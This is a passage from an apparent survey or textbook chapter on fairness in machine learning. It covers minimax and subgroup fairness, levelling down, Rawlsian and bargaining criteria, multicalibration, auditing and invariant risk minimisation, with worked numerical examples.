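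In the noisy version of the two-group example, where group B has a variance of 9, equalising the risks leaves both groups worse off than minimax does. Minimax chooses $\theta = 2$, with risks of 5 for A and 9 for B. The risks are equal only at $\theta = 3$, where both are 10. Diana and colleagues mention systems that predict which children are at risk of abuse at home. Most of the families involved are disadvantaged, so raising one group's error rate to match another's would mostly harm disadvantaged families.

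### The argument from levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, develop this objection into a general argument. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, meaning it flags a smaller share of those who will develop the disease. The developers can relabel the least certain Black patients from low to high risk, which causes more false alarms but catches more cancers. At some point further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap in recall remains. The developers could close it by relabelling some white patients from high to low risk, but this would miss more cancers among white patients without benefiting any Black patient.

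The argument runs as follows:

1. A measure of equality between groups improves whenever the gap shrinks, whichever group moves.
2. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the measure. Changing uncertain predictions costs the least accuracy, and both groups have uncertain cases, so the cheapest solution lowers the better-served group's rate as well as raising the other's.
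3. Some of the better-served group's loss does nothing for the other group.
4. Where correct predictions are valuable in themselves, as in diagnosis, this loss harms people.
5. A change that harms some people and benefits nobody is not an improvement.
6. Satisfying an equality measure is therefore not enough to justify a model.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult income data. Equalising the rate of positive predictions, or the true positive rate, raised that rate for women and lowered it for men, while equalising true negative rates did the reverse. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed gaps in recall by lowering average recall in every group. Developers can easily miss these losses because the usual report gives only the size of the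 gap.

The third premise is harder to establish, since a fall in men's rate does not show that the fall was unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore tried a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach at least a given rate. On Adult, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to equal men's without changing men's. Overall accuracy was lower than with the usual method, and most of these comparisons use only training data. The solution also produces more positive predictions in total. A hospital can issue more warnings, so the premise holds for cancer screening. It often fails when the good is scarce, because an employer with ten vacancies, for example, can't hire more women without hiring fewer men.

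Strict egalitarians, who think equality is good in itself, reject the fifth premise. They hold that if people had unequal access to public housing, abolishing it would be an improvement in at least one respect. Few philosophers think that equality is all that matters. Pluralist egalitarians also value welfare, so they can hold that the levelled-down cancer system is better in one respect but worse overall. This reply defends egalitarianism, but it does not justify judging a model by the equality measure alone, because someone still has to weigh equality against the missed cancers.

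A more practical reply is that levelling down may help people later. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, in order to hasten same-sex marriage. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, closed its public swimming pools to keep Black residents out, a decision the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971. A developer might follow Benton County's example and degrade a model for the majority so that a company can't sell it until it works for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such a plan could justify levelling down, but they object that fairness software levels down automatically, usually without any such plan.

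### What minimax can still cost

With the Pareto condition, minimax never levels down, since it rejects a model if another would lower one group's risk without raising any other group's. But it doesn't limit how much one group may lose so that another can gain. In the noisy example, minimax requires moving from $\theta = 1.9$ to $\theta = 2$, which lowers B's risk from 9.01 to 9 and raises A's from 4.61 to 5. Each member of A loses 39 times what each member of B gains, and because A is nine times larger, the total loss is 351 times the total gain.

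Philosophers have less extreme ways to favour the worse off, and Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) express several of them as formulas in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. Prioritarianism gives the worst-off group's welfare a larger but finite weight $k$. If lower risk stands in for welfare, this means minimising $R_A + kR_B$ in the example, which gives $\theta = 2k/(k+1)$. With $k = 3$, $\theta$ is 1.5 and the risks are 3.25 and 9.25. Minimax is the limit as $k$ grows without bound. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach an acceptable minimum and tolerates inequality above it. Minimum rate constraints have this form, as does the cap used by Diana and colleagues. A cap of 10 in the example would allow $\theta = 1$, with a risk of only 2 for A. But somebody has to justify the cap, and it can be too low for any model to meet, as a cap of 8 would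 be in the example.

### The appeal to Rawls

Machine learning researchers often cite the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the best-known defence of giving priority to the worst off. Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) places the principle within Rawls's wider theory, in which equal basic liberties take precedence over it. A system could therefore pass a statistical fairness test and still be unjust because it violates people's rights.

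Minimax fairness resembles Rawls's difference principle in one respect. According to *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023), the principle also concerns the absolute level of welfare rather than differences between groups, although some Rawls scholars dispute this reading. Machine learning papers sometimes blur the distinction. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "Rawlsian fairness" to mean smaller gaps in performance between groups. Making the model worse for the better-served groups would shrink those gaps, so the paper's method also has to keep the average loss low.

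Otherwise, the likeness to Rawls is weak. Rawls was concerned with life prospects, meaning the rights, opportunities, income and wealth that people can expect under their society's basic institutions. Prediction loss only counts mistakes. The hypothetical lender described earlier makes the same number of mistakes in both groups, so minimax fairness has nothing to correct. But if a loan is worth +1 to someone who repays it, −1 to someone who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0, then group 1 gains 30 points from 40 repaid loans and 10 defaults, while group 2 gains 0 from 16 of each. Baumann and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the developer to specify what each decision is worth to the people affected before applying maximin or another rule. The group with the highest loss is also not always the least advantaged. On the Adult data, for example, minimax training would give priority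 to men.

Critics also object to the scale at which researchers apply the principle. Rawls called it a macro principle, not a micro one. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that researchers who borrow principles meant for the basic structure of society are left without principles for individual actions and local decisions. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) defends applying Rawls's principles to AI. It argues that the basic structure is made up of social and technical systems whose workings AI increasingly shapes, so principles of justice apply to AI that operates there. The argument is convincing for a system that allocates credit or medical care across a country, but much less so for one shop's recommendation software. Even in the national case, it supports judging the whole system by its effects on people's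 lives, and the model's loss measures only part of those effects.

Applying the principle to each system separately may not help the worst off overall. Suppose two institutions each choose between two policies. The first can give groups A and B benefits of (4, 3) or (10, 2), and the second can give them (3, 4) or (2, 10). If each institution protects its own worst-off group, they choose (4, 3) and (3, 4), and each group gets a total of 7. The other two policies would have given each group 12. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues from examples and simulations that applying the principle locally does not secure fairness across society, and suggests that taxing billionaires or a universal basic income might do more.

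Other philosophers think Rawls chose the wrong measure. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (2020) takes up the objection of capability theorists, who judge justice by what people are able to do and be. In a city without ramps, a wheelchair user has fewer options than someone who can walk and has the same income. This is a problem for Rawls, and a bigger one for anyone who measures justice by prediction loss, which is further removed from people's lives than income is. Minimax fairness may still be right for a particular system, but citing Rawls is not enough to justify it, because the case has to rest on how that system's errors affect people.

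### Groups that are harder to predict

Even if prediction error is what matters, the group with the highest risk may simply be the hardest to predict. In the two-group example, let $v$ be the variance in B. The group risks are equal at $\theta = (3 + v)/4$, and minimax chooses this point as long as $v$ is at most 5. For larger values, the point of equal risk lies beyond B's mean, so minimax stays at $\theta = 2$. At $v = 9$, moving from ERM to minimax lowers B's risk from 12.24 to its minimum of 9 and raises A's from 1.04 to 5.

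Minimax regret takes each group's risk and subtracts the group's floor, which is the lowest risk any available model achieves for that group. This is Słowik and Bottou's calibrated objective with the floors as constants, so in the example the solution stays at $\theta = 1$ however noisy B is.

Using regret also makes a moral assumption, that nobody is at fault for a high floor. But the floor depends on which features the developer has collected. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores predict default less reliably for historically underserved groups. If B's noise comes from thin credit records, a lender that subtracts it is treating its own lack of information as unavoidable. Better data might lower the floor, but changing $\theta$ cannot.

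Unequal noise can even make levelling down look efficient. Fallah and colleagues study a frontier of models that no other model beats on both groups' errors and the gap between them. At $v = 9$, every $\theta$ from 2 to 3 is on this frontier, because raising $\theta$ over this range shrinks the gap, even though it increases both groups' errors.

### Fairness as a bargain

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, compare such standards by treating the groups as parties that have to agree on one model $f$. If they fail to agree, everyone gets a baseline model $f_0$, for instance one that always predicts the average. Each group's ideal is the model that suits it best, with risk $R_g^*$. Four fairness criteria then correspond to four solutions from bargaining theory:

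| Criterion | Objective | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss | $\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$ | Rawlsian |
| Gain over the baseline | $\max_f \min_g\, [R_g(f_0) - R_g(f)]$ | Egalitarian |
| Regret | $\min_f \max_g\, [R_g(f) - R_g^*]$ | Equal loss |
| Relative improvement | $\max_f \min_g\, \dfrac{R_g(f_0) - R_g(f)}{R_g(f_0) - R_g^*}$ | Kalai–Smorodinsky |

Relative improvement is the share of the possible gain that a group receives. To compare the four, suppose the model in the noisy example replaces an old rule that used −1 for everyone. The old rule's risk is 2 for A and 18 for B, so A can gain at most 1 and B at most 9.

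| Criterion | $\theta$ | Risk in A | Risk in B | Share of possible gain, A | Share of possible gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss | 2 | 5 | 9 | −300% | 100% |
| Regret | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0% | 89% |
| Relative improvement | 0.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 75% | 75% |
| Gain over the baseline | 0 | 1 | 13 | 100% | 56% |

All four choices are Pareto optimal, so Pareto efficiency doesn't rule any of them out. Han and colleagues compare them by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable bargain might meet. All four criteria treat the groups symmetrically. Adding a constant to one group's risk does not affect gain, regret or relative improvement, because the same constant is added to the baseline and the ideal and cancels. It does affect worst-group loss, which is why B's extra noise moved $\theta$ from 1 to 2.

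Scale invariance requires that multiplying one group's losses by a constant makes no difference. Of the four, only relative improvement satisfies it, which matters if a unit of loss does not mean the same thing in each group. The advantage of gain over the baseline is that no group ends up worse off when better models become available, as long as the baseline stays the same. Regret guarantees this only if the groups' ideals also stay the same. Relative improvement gives a more limited guarantee, that a wider choice of models can't hurt a group if the baseline and the other group's ideal stay the same.

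For two groups, Kalai and Smorodinsky proved in 1975 that only their solution combines Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and this limited monotonicity. No solution satisfies all four conditions for three or more groups. Han and colleagues weaken the monotonicity condition and break ties by improving the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on. They do not claim that relative improvement is always best. Gain over the baseline is the better choice for a developer who cares more about the stronger monotonicity than about scale invariance.

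Maximising the worst group's relative improvement also never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline scores zero for every group, so the best worst-case score can't be negative. Minimising worst-group loss or regret can leave some groups worse off than the baseline.

However, this protection depends on the baseline. If the old rule had used 3 instead of −1, relative improvement would choose $\theta = 1.5$ rather than 0.5. Han and colleagues recommend a simple default, such as the average, and advise against a model that already reflects a compromise between the groups. They argue that changing the baseline creates a different bargaining problem. This is mathematically reasonable, but it means that whoever picks the baseline largely decides the outcome.

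Their main example uses 2018 census survey data on full-time workers in North Dakota. A linear model predicts income from age alone, and the baseline is the average income. Age is about ten times more useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes than white workers'. Minimax regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over the baseline but gives white workers −74%, so predictions for white workers are worse than if the model had ignored age. Maximin relative improvement gives both groups 57%.

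Equal percentage improvements can still differ in absolute size, though. If white workers' possible improvement is 1 unit of error, non-white workers' is about 10. Switching from regret to relative improvement then lowers white workers' error by about 1.3 units and raises non-white workers' by about 2.5. Someone who cares about the absolute size of errors could reasonably prefer regret here. The pattern is reversed in Hawaii, where age predicts income better for white workers, and regret gives non-white workers 24% of their possible improvement and white workers 78%.

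Such asymmetries are common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and division by sex or race, and in 26% of them one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. In North Dakota, adding education, marital status and householder status to a model that uses age reduces the imbalance, with white workers' possible improvement rising from about a tenth of non-white workers' to about a third.

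## Many overlapping subgroups

All the standards above start from a list of groups. The list usually has one group for each value of each sensitive attribute, such as women, men, black people and white people. A classifier can meet a standard for every group on the list and still fail badly on combinations of those groups.

### Fair by sex, fair by race

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves only black men and white women. With 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of sex and race, it approves half the applicants of each sex and half of each race, but no black women or white men.

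| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The classifier approves 50% of men, women, black applicants and white applicants, so independence holds for sex and for race. Yet it refuses every black woman and every white man. If half of the applicants in each combination of sex and race would repay, separation also holds for each attribute, although the false positive rate is 100% for black men and white women and 0% for black women and white men.

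Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen unintentionally. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites 2019 experiments in which several common fairness methods often passed tests on single attributes but treated groups defined by combinations of attributes very differently.

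Listing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, and attributes measured on a scale, such as age, allow infinitely many subgroups. A standard also cannot protect every subset of people, since any imperfect classifier fails the subset it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect a class $\mathcal{G}$ of subgroups that simple rules on the sensitive attributes can pick out. A rule might be "female and over 60", or it might require a weighted sum of attributes to exceed a threshold.

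For a subgroup $g$, let $\alpha(g)$ be its share of the population and $\beta(g)$ the absolute difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. A classifier satisfies subgroup fairness at level $\gamma$ if

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}$$

The false-positive version compares false positive rates, and $\alpha(g)$ becomes the share of the population that is in $g$ and has a negative label. For approvals of black women in the table, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the product is 0.125.

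Disparities are weighted by subgroup size because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people, but this leaves small subgroups with little protection. At $\gamma = 0.01$, the approval rate of a subgroup containing a quarter of the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 4 percentage points, and that of a subgroup containing a tenth by up to 10. A classifier could refuse every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and still pass. Minimax group fairness, by contrast, gives a group's risk the same importance whatever its size.

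### Why auditing is hard

Suppose an auditor receives each person's sensitive attributes and the classifier's decision and must find a subgroup that violates the criterion. Checking one subgroup is easy, but there may be far too many to check one by one.

Kearns and colleagues showed that this search is equivalent to a prediction problem. If the classifier approves half of all people, someone who knows only whether each person belongs to $g$ can correctly guess a share $\tfrac12 + 2\,\alpha(g)\beta(g)$ of the decisions. In the table, the rule "refused if a black woman, otherwise approved" correctly predicts 300 of the 400 decisions, which is 75%, or $\tfrac12 + 2 \times 0.125$. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a subgroup that the classifier treats differently. The auditor should therefore look for the rule in $\mathcal{G}$ that best predicts the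 decisions from the sensitive attributes alone.

Computer scientists call this agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does about as well as the best in a class, without assuming that any rule in the class is perfect. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no efficient algorithm can audit even simple classes, such as all combinations of yes-or-no attributes or all thresholds on weighted sums.

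These results concern the worst case, but methods such as logistic regression often learn such rules well on real data. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that learns well on a given dataset can also audit it. If an auditor finds a badly treated subgroup, anyone can check the finding, but a search that finds none gives weaker evidence because it may have missed one.

### The learner and the auditor

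To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game. The learner tries to minimise the error rate, and the auditor penalises violations of subgroup fairness. In the version they tested, for false positives, each round has three steps:

1. The learner trains a classifier that minimises its error plus the average of the auditor's penalties so far.
2. The auditor takes the mixture of all classifiers trained so far and searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap $\alpha(g)\beta(g)$.
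3. If the gap exceeds $\gamma$, the auditor adds a penalty for that subgroup. If its false positive rate is too high, false positives among its members become more costly to the learner. If the rate is too low, they become cheaper.

As in Diana and colleagues' method, the final predictor is a random mixture of the classifiers. A more elaborate version is guaranteed to get close to the optimum in a polynomial number of rounds, provided both players can solve their learning problems. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 100 million rounds, which is far from practical. The simpler version has a guarantee only in the limit, but it had mostly settled after about 8,000 rounds.

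The experiment used data on 1,994 US communities, and the task was to predict which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The learner used 122 features. The auditor could define subgroups by any threshold on a weighted sum of 18 of them, mostly racial statistics. Always predicting "low crime" gives an error rate of about 30%. The game produced classifiers ranging from one with an error rate of about 21% and no unfairness that the auditor could find to one with an error rate of 12% and a weighted gap of 0.025. A gap of 0.025 could mean that the false positive rate differs from the overall rate by 25 percentage points in a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of all communities. Kearns and colleagues measured both error and fairness on the training data, so the results do not show how accurate or fair the classifiers would be on other data.

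Subgroup fairness still requires equality, so it can level down. When a subgroup's false positive rate is too high, the penalty also reduces the loss for each false positive outside the subgroup. If the penalty is large enough, making those false positives lowers the total loss.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require something else of subgroups: that scores be correct in all of them. Let $f(X)$ be a predicted probability and $\mathcal{C}$ a class of groups, which may overlap. The predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ (here an error margin, not a group's share) if

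$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X) = v,\; X \in S\,] - v\,\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } v$$

with an exception for scores that cover only a small fraction of a group. This extends the calibration within groups that Kleinberg and colleagues required to many overlapping groups.

Calibration for a few large groups is much weaker than multicalibration. A bank could score everyone in a poor community at the community's average repayment rate. The scores would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who are very likely to repay would get the same score as their neighbours. Multicalibration rules this out if the data can identify those members and $\mathcal{C}$ includes them.

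An algorithm can reach multicalibration by repeated correction:

1. Start with any scores, such as 0.5 for everyone or the output of an existing model.
2. For each group in $\mathcal{C}$ and each score, take the group's members with that score and find the fraction with a positive label.
3. If the fraction differs from the score by more than the tolerance, shift these people's scores by the difference.
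4. Repeat until no sufficiently large set of people needs correcting.

Suppose a lender gives each of 400 applicants a score of 0.6, with 100 applicants in each combination of housing status (owner or tenant) and location (town or country). The class $\mathcal{C}$ contains owners, tenants, town residents, country residents and one combination, owners in the country.

| | Repay | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
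|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, town | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Owners, country | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tenants, town | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tenants, country | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

At the start, 60% of each group (owners, tenants, town residents and country residents) repay, so all four groups pass. Owners in the country fail, and step 1 lowers their score to 0.4. The only owners who still have a score of 0.6 live in town, and 80% of them repay, so step 2 raises their score. Step 3 corrects town residents who still have 0.6, and step 4 does the same for country residents. All four combinations end up with the right score, although $\mathcal{C}$ contained only one of them.

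The loop has to stop, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Shifting a share $b$ of the population by its average error $d$ lowers the mean squared distance from the truth by $bd^2$. In the example, each step lowers it by $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$, and four steps bring it from 0.04 to 0. A correction for one group may worsen the average error of an overlapping group, but the mean squared distance over the whole population still falls, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

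Finding a group that needs correcting is as hard as the auditor's search above. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration, too, is equivalent in difficulty to weak agnostic learning.

### Correct scores or equal losses

Multicalibration does not require sacrificing one group for another, because the true probabilities satisfy it for every group at once. In the earlier two-group example, minimax involved a trade-off between groups only because the model had to predict the same number for everyone.

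Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration requires almost no loss of accuracy. For any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated one whose squared error exceeds that of the best in the set by less than $6\alpha$. But the corrections may use group membership. If $\mathcal{C}$ includes women or black applicants, a person's score can depend on sex or race, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids in US lending.

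With limited data, too many corrections start to fit noise. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) found a trade-off between calibration and risk that depends on when the algorithm stops. In their simulations, random forests (averages of many decision trees) often had a lower overall error than linear models but a larger bias in some subgroups, so subgroups need checking even when overall accuracy is good. In practice, calibrating by subgroup need not worsen performance. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* describes corrections to models that predict whether genetic variants cause disease. Calibrating these models by subgroup also made several of them better at ranking harmful variants above harmless ones.

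Correct scores do not imply equal losses or equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecast that gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecast is calibrated, but A's mayor could complain that it gave A a much higher chance of rain on sunny days than it gave B. Making those chances equal would make the forecast worse. Similarly, Tay–Sachs disease is more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and a genetic test should predict risk accurately within each population, even if that means more false positives in one.

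The argument is persuasive when the label is a fact such as rain or disease. But multicalibration relies on the recorded label, as separation does, so it has the same weakness when that label reflects past injustice. It also can't make up for missing features. If the lender knows only which community applicants belong to, everyone in that community gets the same score.

### Populations that nobody has sampled

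Protecting many subgroups also protects against some distribution shifts. Suppose a researcher has labelled data from a source population $s$ and wants to estimate the average outcome in a target population $t$, where only the features are known. Suppose also that people with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in both. Let $w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x)$ be the factor by which people with features $x$ are more common in the target. The average error of the predictions there is

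$$\mathbb{E}_t[\,Y - f(X)\,] = \mathbb{E}_s[\,w(X)\,(Y - f(X))\,]$$

The right-hand side needs only source data. $\mathcal{C}$ can contain weights as well as yes-or-no groups, and if it contains $w$, multicalibration on the source keeps this quantity close to zero. A subgroup is the extreme case in which the target population contains only members of that subgroup.

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) compared this with the standard method, propensity scoring, which reweights the source data to resemble a particular target and has to be repeated for each new one. They call a predictor universally adaptable if its estimate for any target is nearly as good as the one from propensity scoring. They proved that multicalibration over the corresponding weights is enough to guarantee this. A weaker condition called multiaccuracy is also enough. It requires the weighted errors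 to average out overall, but not separately at each predicted score.

They tested the idea on two US health surveys with different mixes of people, using the first, which had 20,050 adults, to estimate 15-year mortality in the second. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points for some of the groups.

| | No adjustment | Propensity scoring | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
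|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 8.63 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

Multicalibration reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 subgroups, but not among people aged 75 and over. Propensity scores fitted separately for each subgroup did slightly better for black people and clearly better for Hispanic people, but they require a new model for each one. An error of 1.76 percentage points is large for people aged 18 to 24, since only 2.23% of them died.

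The result depends on $\mathcal{C}$ containing weights that resemble the actual shift. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout under artificially extreme shifts. A predictor corrected with decision trees did well when the shift followed a decision tree, but made considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic model. Ye and Li showed that the corrections can combine into a richer set of functions than the original class. This widens the range of shifts covered, but the weights still have to lie in or near that richer set.

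### When the outcomes change too

Reweighting by features does not help if people with the same features have different outcomes in the target than in the training data, as when the same qualifications earn more in one occupation than in another. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration to weights $h(x, y)$ that depend on the label as well as the features. If these weights include the ratio between each environment's distribution and the pooled one, then people with the same score must have the same average outcome in every environment. Wu and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to the kind of invariance that IRM seeks.

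The extension loses the main advantage of ordinary multicalibration, which is the guarantee that a suitable predictor exists. With the weight $h(x,y) = y$, for instance, the predictor would have to predict every label exactly, which is impossible if labels are noisy. Accuracy and invariance can also conflict, so the training algorithm may return a model with higher risk than the one it started from.

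Wu and colleagues tested the method on census income data, with occupations as environments. When they chose settings by average performance on the training environments, its root-mean-square error in new occupations was 0.428, compared with 0.487 for ERM, 0.481 for group DRO and 0.466 for IRM. A model trained on the new occupations reached 0.332, so most of the gap between ERM and that model remained. When predicting poverty from satellite images, the method's advantage over ERM was much smaller than the variation between runs.

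### How many subgroups the data can protect

The number of subgroups matters less than their size. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% sure that every subgroup's measured approval rate is within 5 percentage points of the true one. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all subgroups together) gives the number of people needed in each:

| Subgroups | People needed in each |
|---|---|
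| 1 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 |

The number of people needed in each subgroup grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so a million subgroups need less than five times as many people in each as a single subgroup does. Subgroups overlap, so one person can count towards thousands of them. But with 1,000 subgroups, a random sample needs about 212,000 people if the smallest subgroup makes up 1% of the population, and about 2.1 million if it makes up 0.1%. Measuring false positive rates takes even more people, because only those with a negative label count.

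Learning a multicalibrated predictor takes more data than checking a fixed classifier. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the sample size is proportional to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is now the smallest group's share of the population. Halving that share requires almost three times as much data, and halving the tolerance $\alpha$ about 45 times as much. One reason is that each correction changes which people have a given score, so the algorithm keeps asking new questions of the same data and could end up fitting its accidents. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much any one person's record can influence the answers.

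Small subgroups cause trouble in training as well. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M2FGB*, adapt gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding one small decision tree at a time, to protect combinations such as sex and race. Their objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\,R(\theta) + \lambda \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the minimax objective. Pereira and colleagues keep some weight on the average, partly because a model trained only for the worst subgroup may generalise poorly if that subgroup is small. Including the average also lets training keep improving the model for everyone else once the worst subgroup can improve no further.

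### Auditing from outside

Laws increasingly require audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some automated decision systems, and the EU's AI Act sets audit requirements for high-risk systems. An outside auditor usually has to query the model without seeing inside it, and the owner may want to keep the model secret or hide its bias.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose an auditor that chooses its queries to learn how the model's decisions differ between groups, without reconstructing the model. They bound the number of queries and extend the method to model owners who falsify some answers, provided the chance of a false answer stays below one half. The method measures the largest difference in average prediction between any two groups, but the groups come from a single attribute and do not overlap.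 Separate audits by sex and by race would both pass the classifier that approves only black men and white women. To catch it, the auditor would have to treat each combination as a separate group, and the number of groups doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute.

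## Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO protects a model against new mixtures of the groups in its training data. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted protection against conditions that no such mixture can reproduce, such as a hospital whose scanner works unlike any scanner in the training hospitals. Write $R_e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ for the set of all environments the model might meet, including those that nobody has sampled. The aim is then

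$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f)$$

The training data come from a small subset of the environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. It is impossible to compute a maximum over environments that have no data, so the approach needs an assumption about what stays the same in every environment.

### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

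$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ by a weighted sum $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ with the smallest squared error. The best weights are:

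| Features used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone is the same in both environments, but it is much less accurate on the training data. $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with a little noise, so the best rule that uses both features has a risk of 0.91 at $\sigma^2 = 10$, compared with 10 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone.

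No weighting of the two environments leads to the stable rule. The risk of any rule is

$$R_e(a_1, a_2) = \sigma^2\big[(1 - a_1 - a_2)^2 + (1 - a_2)^2\big] + a_2^2$$

which is linear in $\sigma^2$. A weighted average of the two training risks is therefore just the risk at some $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20, and the rule that minimises it gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952. ERM with equal amounts of data gives 0.9375. Group DRO, which amounts to a reweighting when losses are convex, does slightly worse. The risk is always higher at $\sigma^2 = 20$, so group DRO fits that environment and gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.952.

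Suppose a sensor fails in a new environment and $X_2$ is stuck at a constant $c$. The risk then contains the term $a_2^2c^2$. With $c = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 10$, the ERM rule has a risk of about 8,800, while the stable rule's risk is still 10. If $c$ can be arbitrarily large, every rule that gives $X_2$ any weight has unbounded worst-case risk. Among the rules that ignore $X_2$, the best is $a_1 = 1$, and its worst-case risk is finite as long as $\sigma^2$ has an upper limit.

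The stable rule is a poor choice if $X_2$ changes only a little. If the new environment adds a constant to $X_2$ and leaves everything else as it was at $\sigma^2 = 10$, the ERM rule remains more accurate until the constant exceeds about 3.2.

### Why causes are the safe features

The rule based on $X_1$ is stable because $X_1$ causes $Y$. The three equations above are a structural equation model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. In the 1940s the economist Trygve Haavelmo recognised that a model predicting a variable from its direct causes stays correct under interventions on the other variables.

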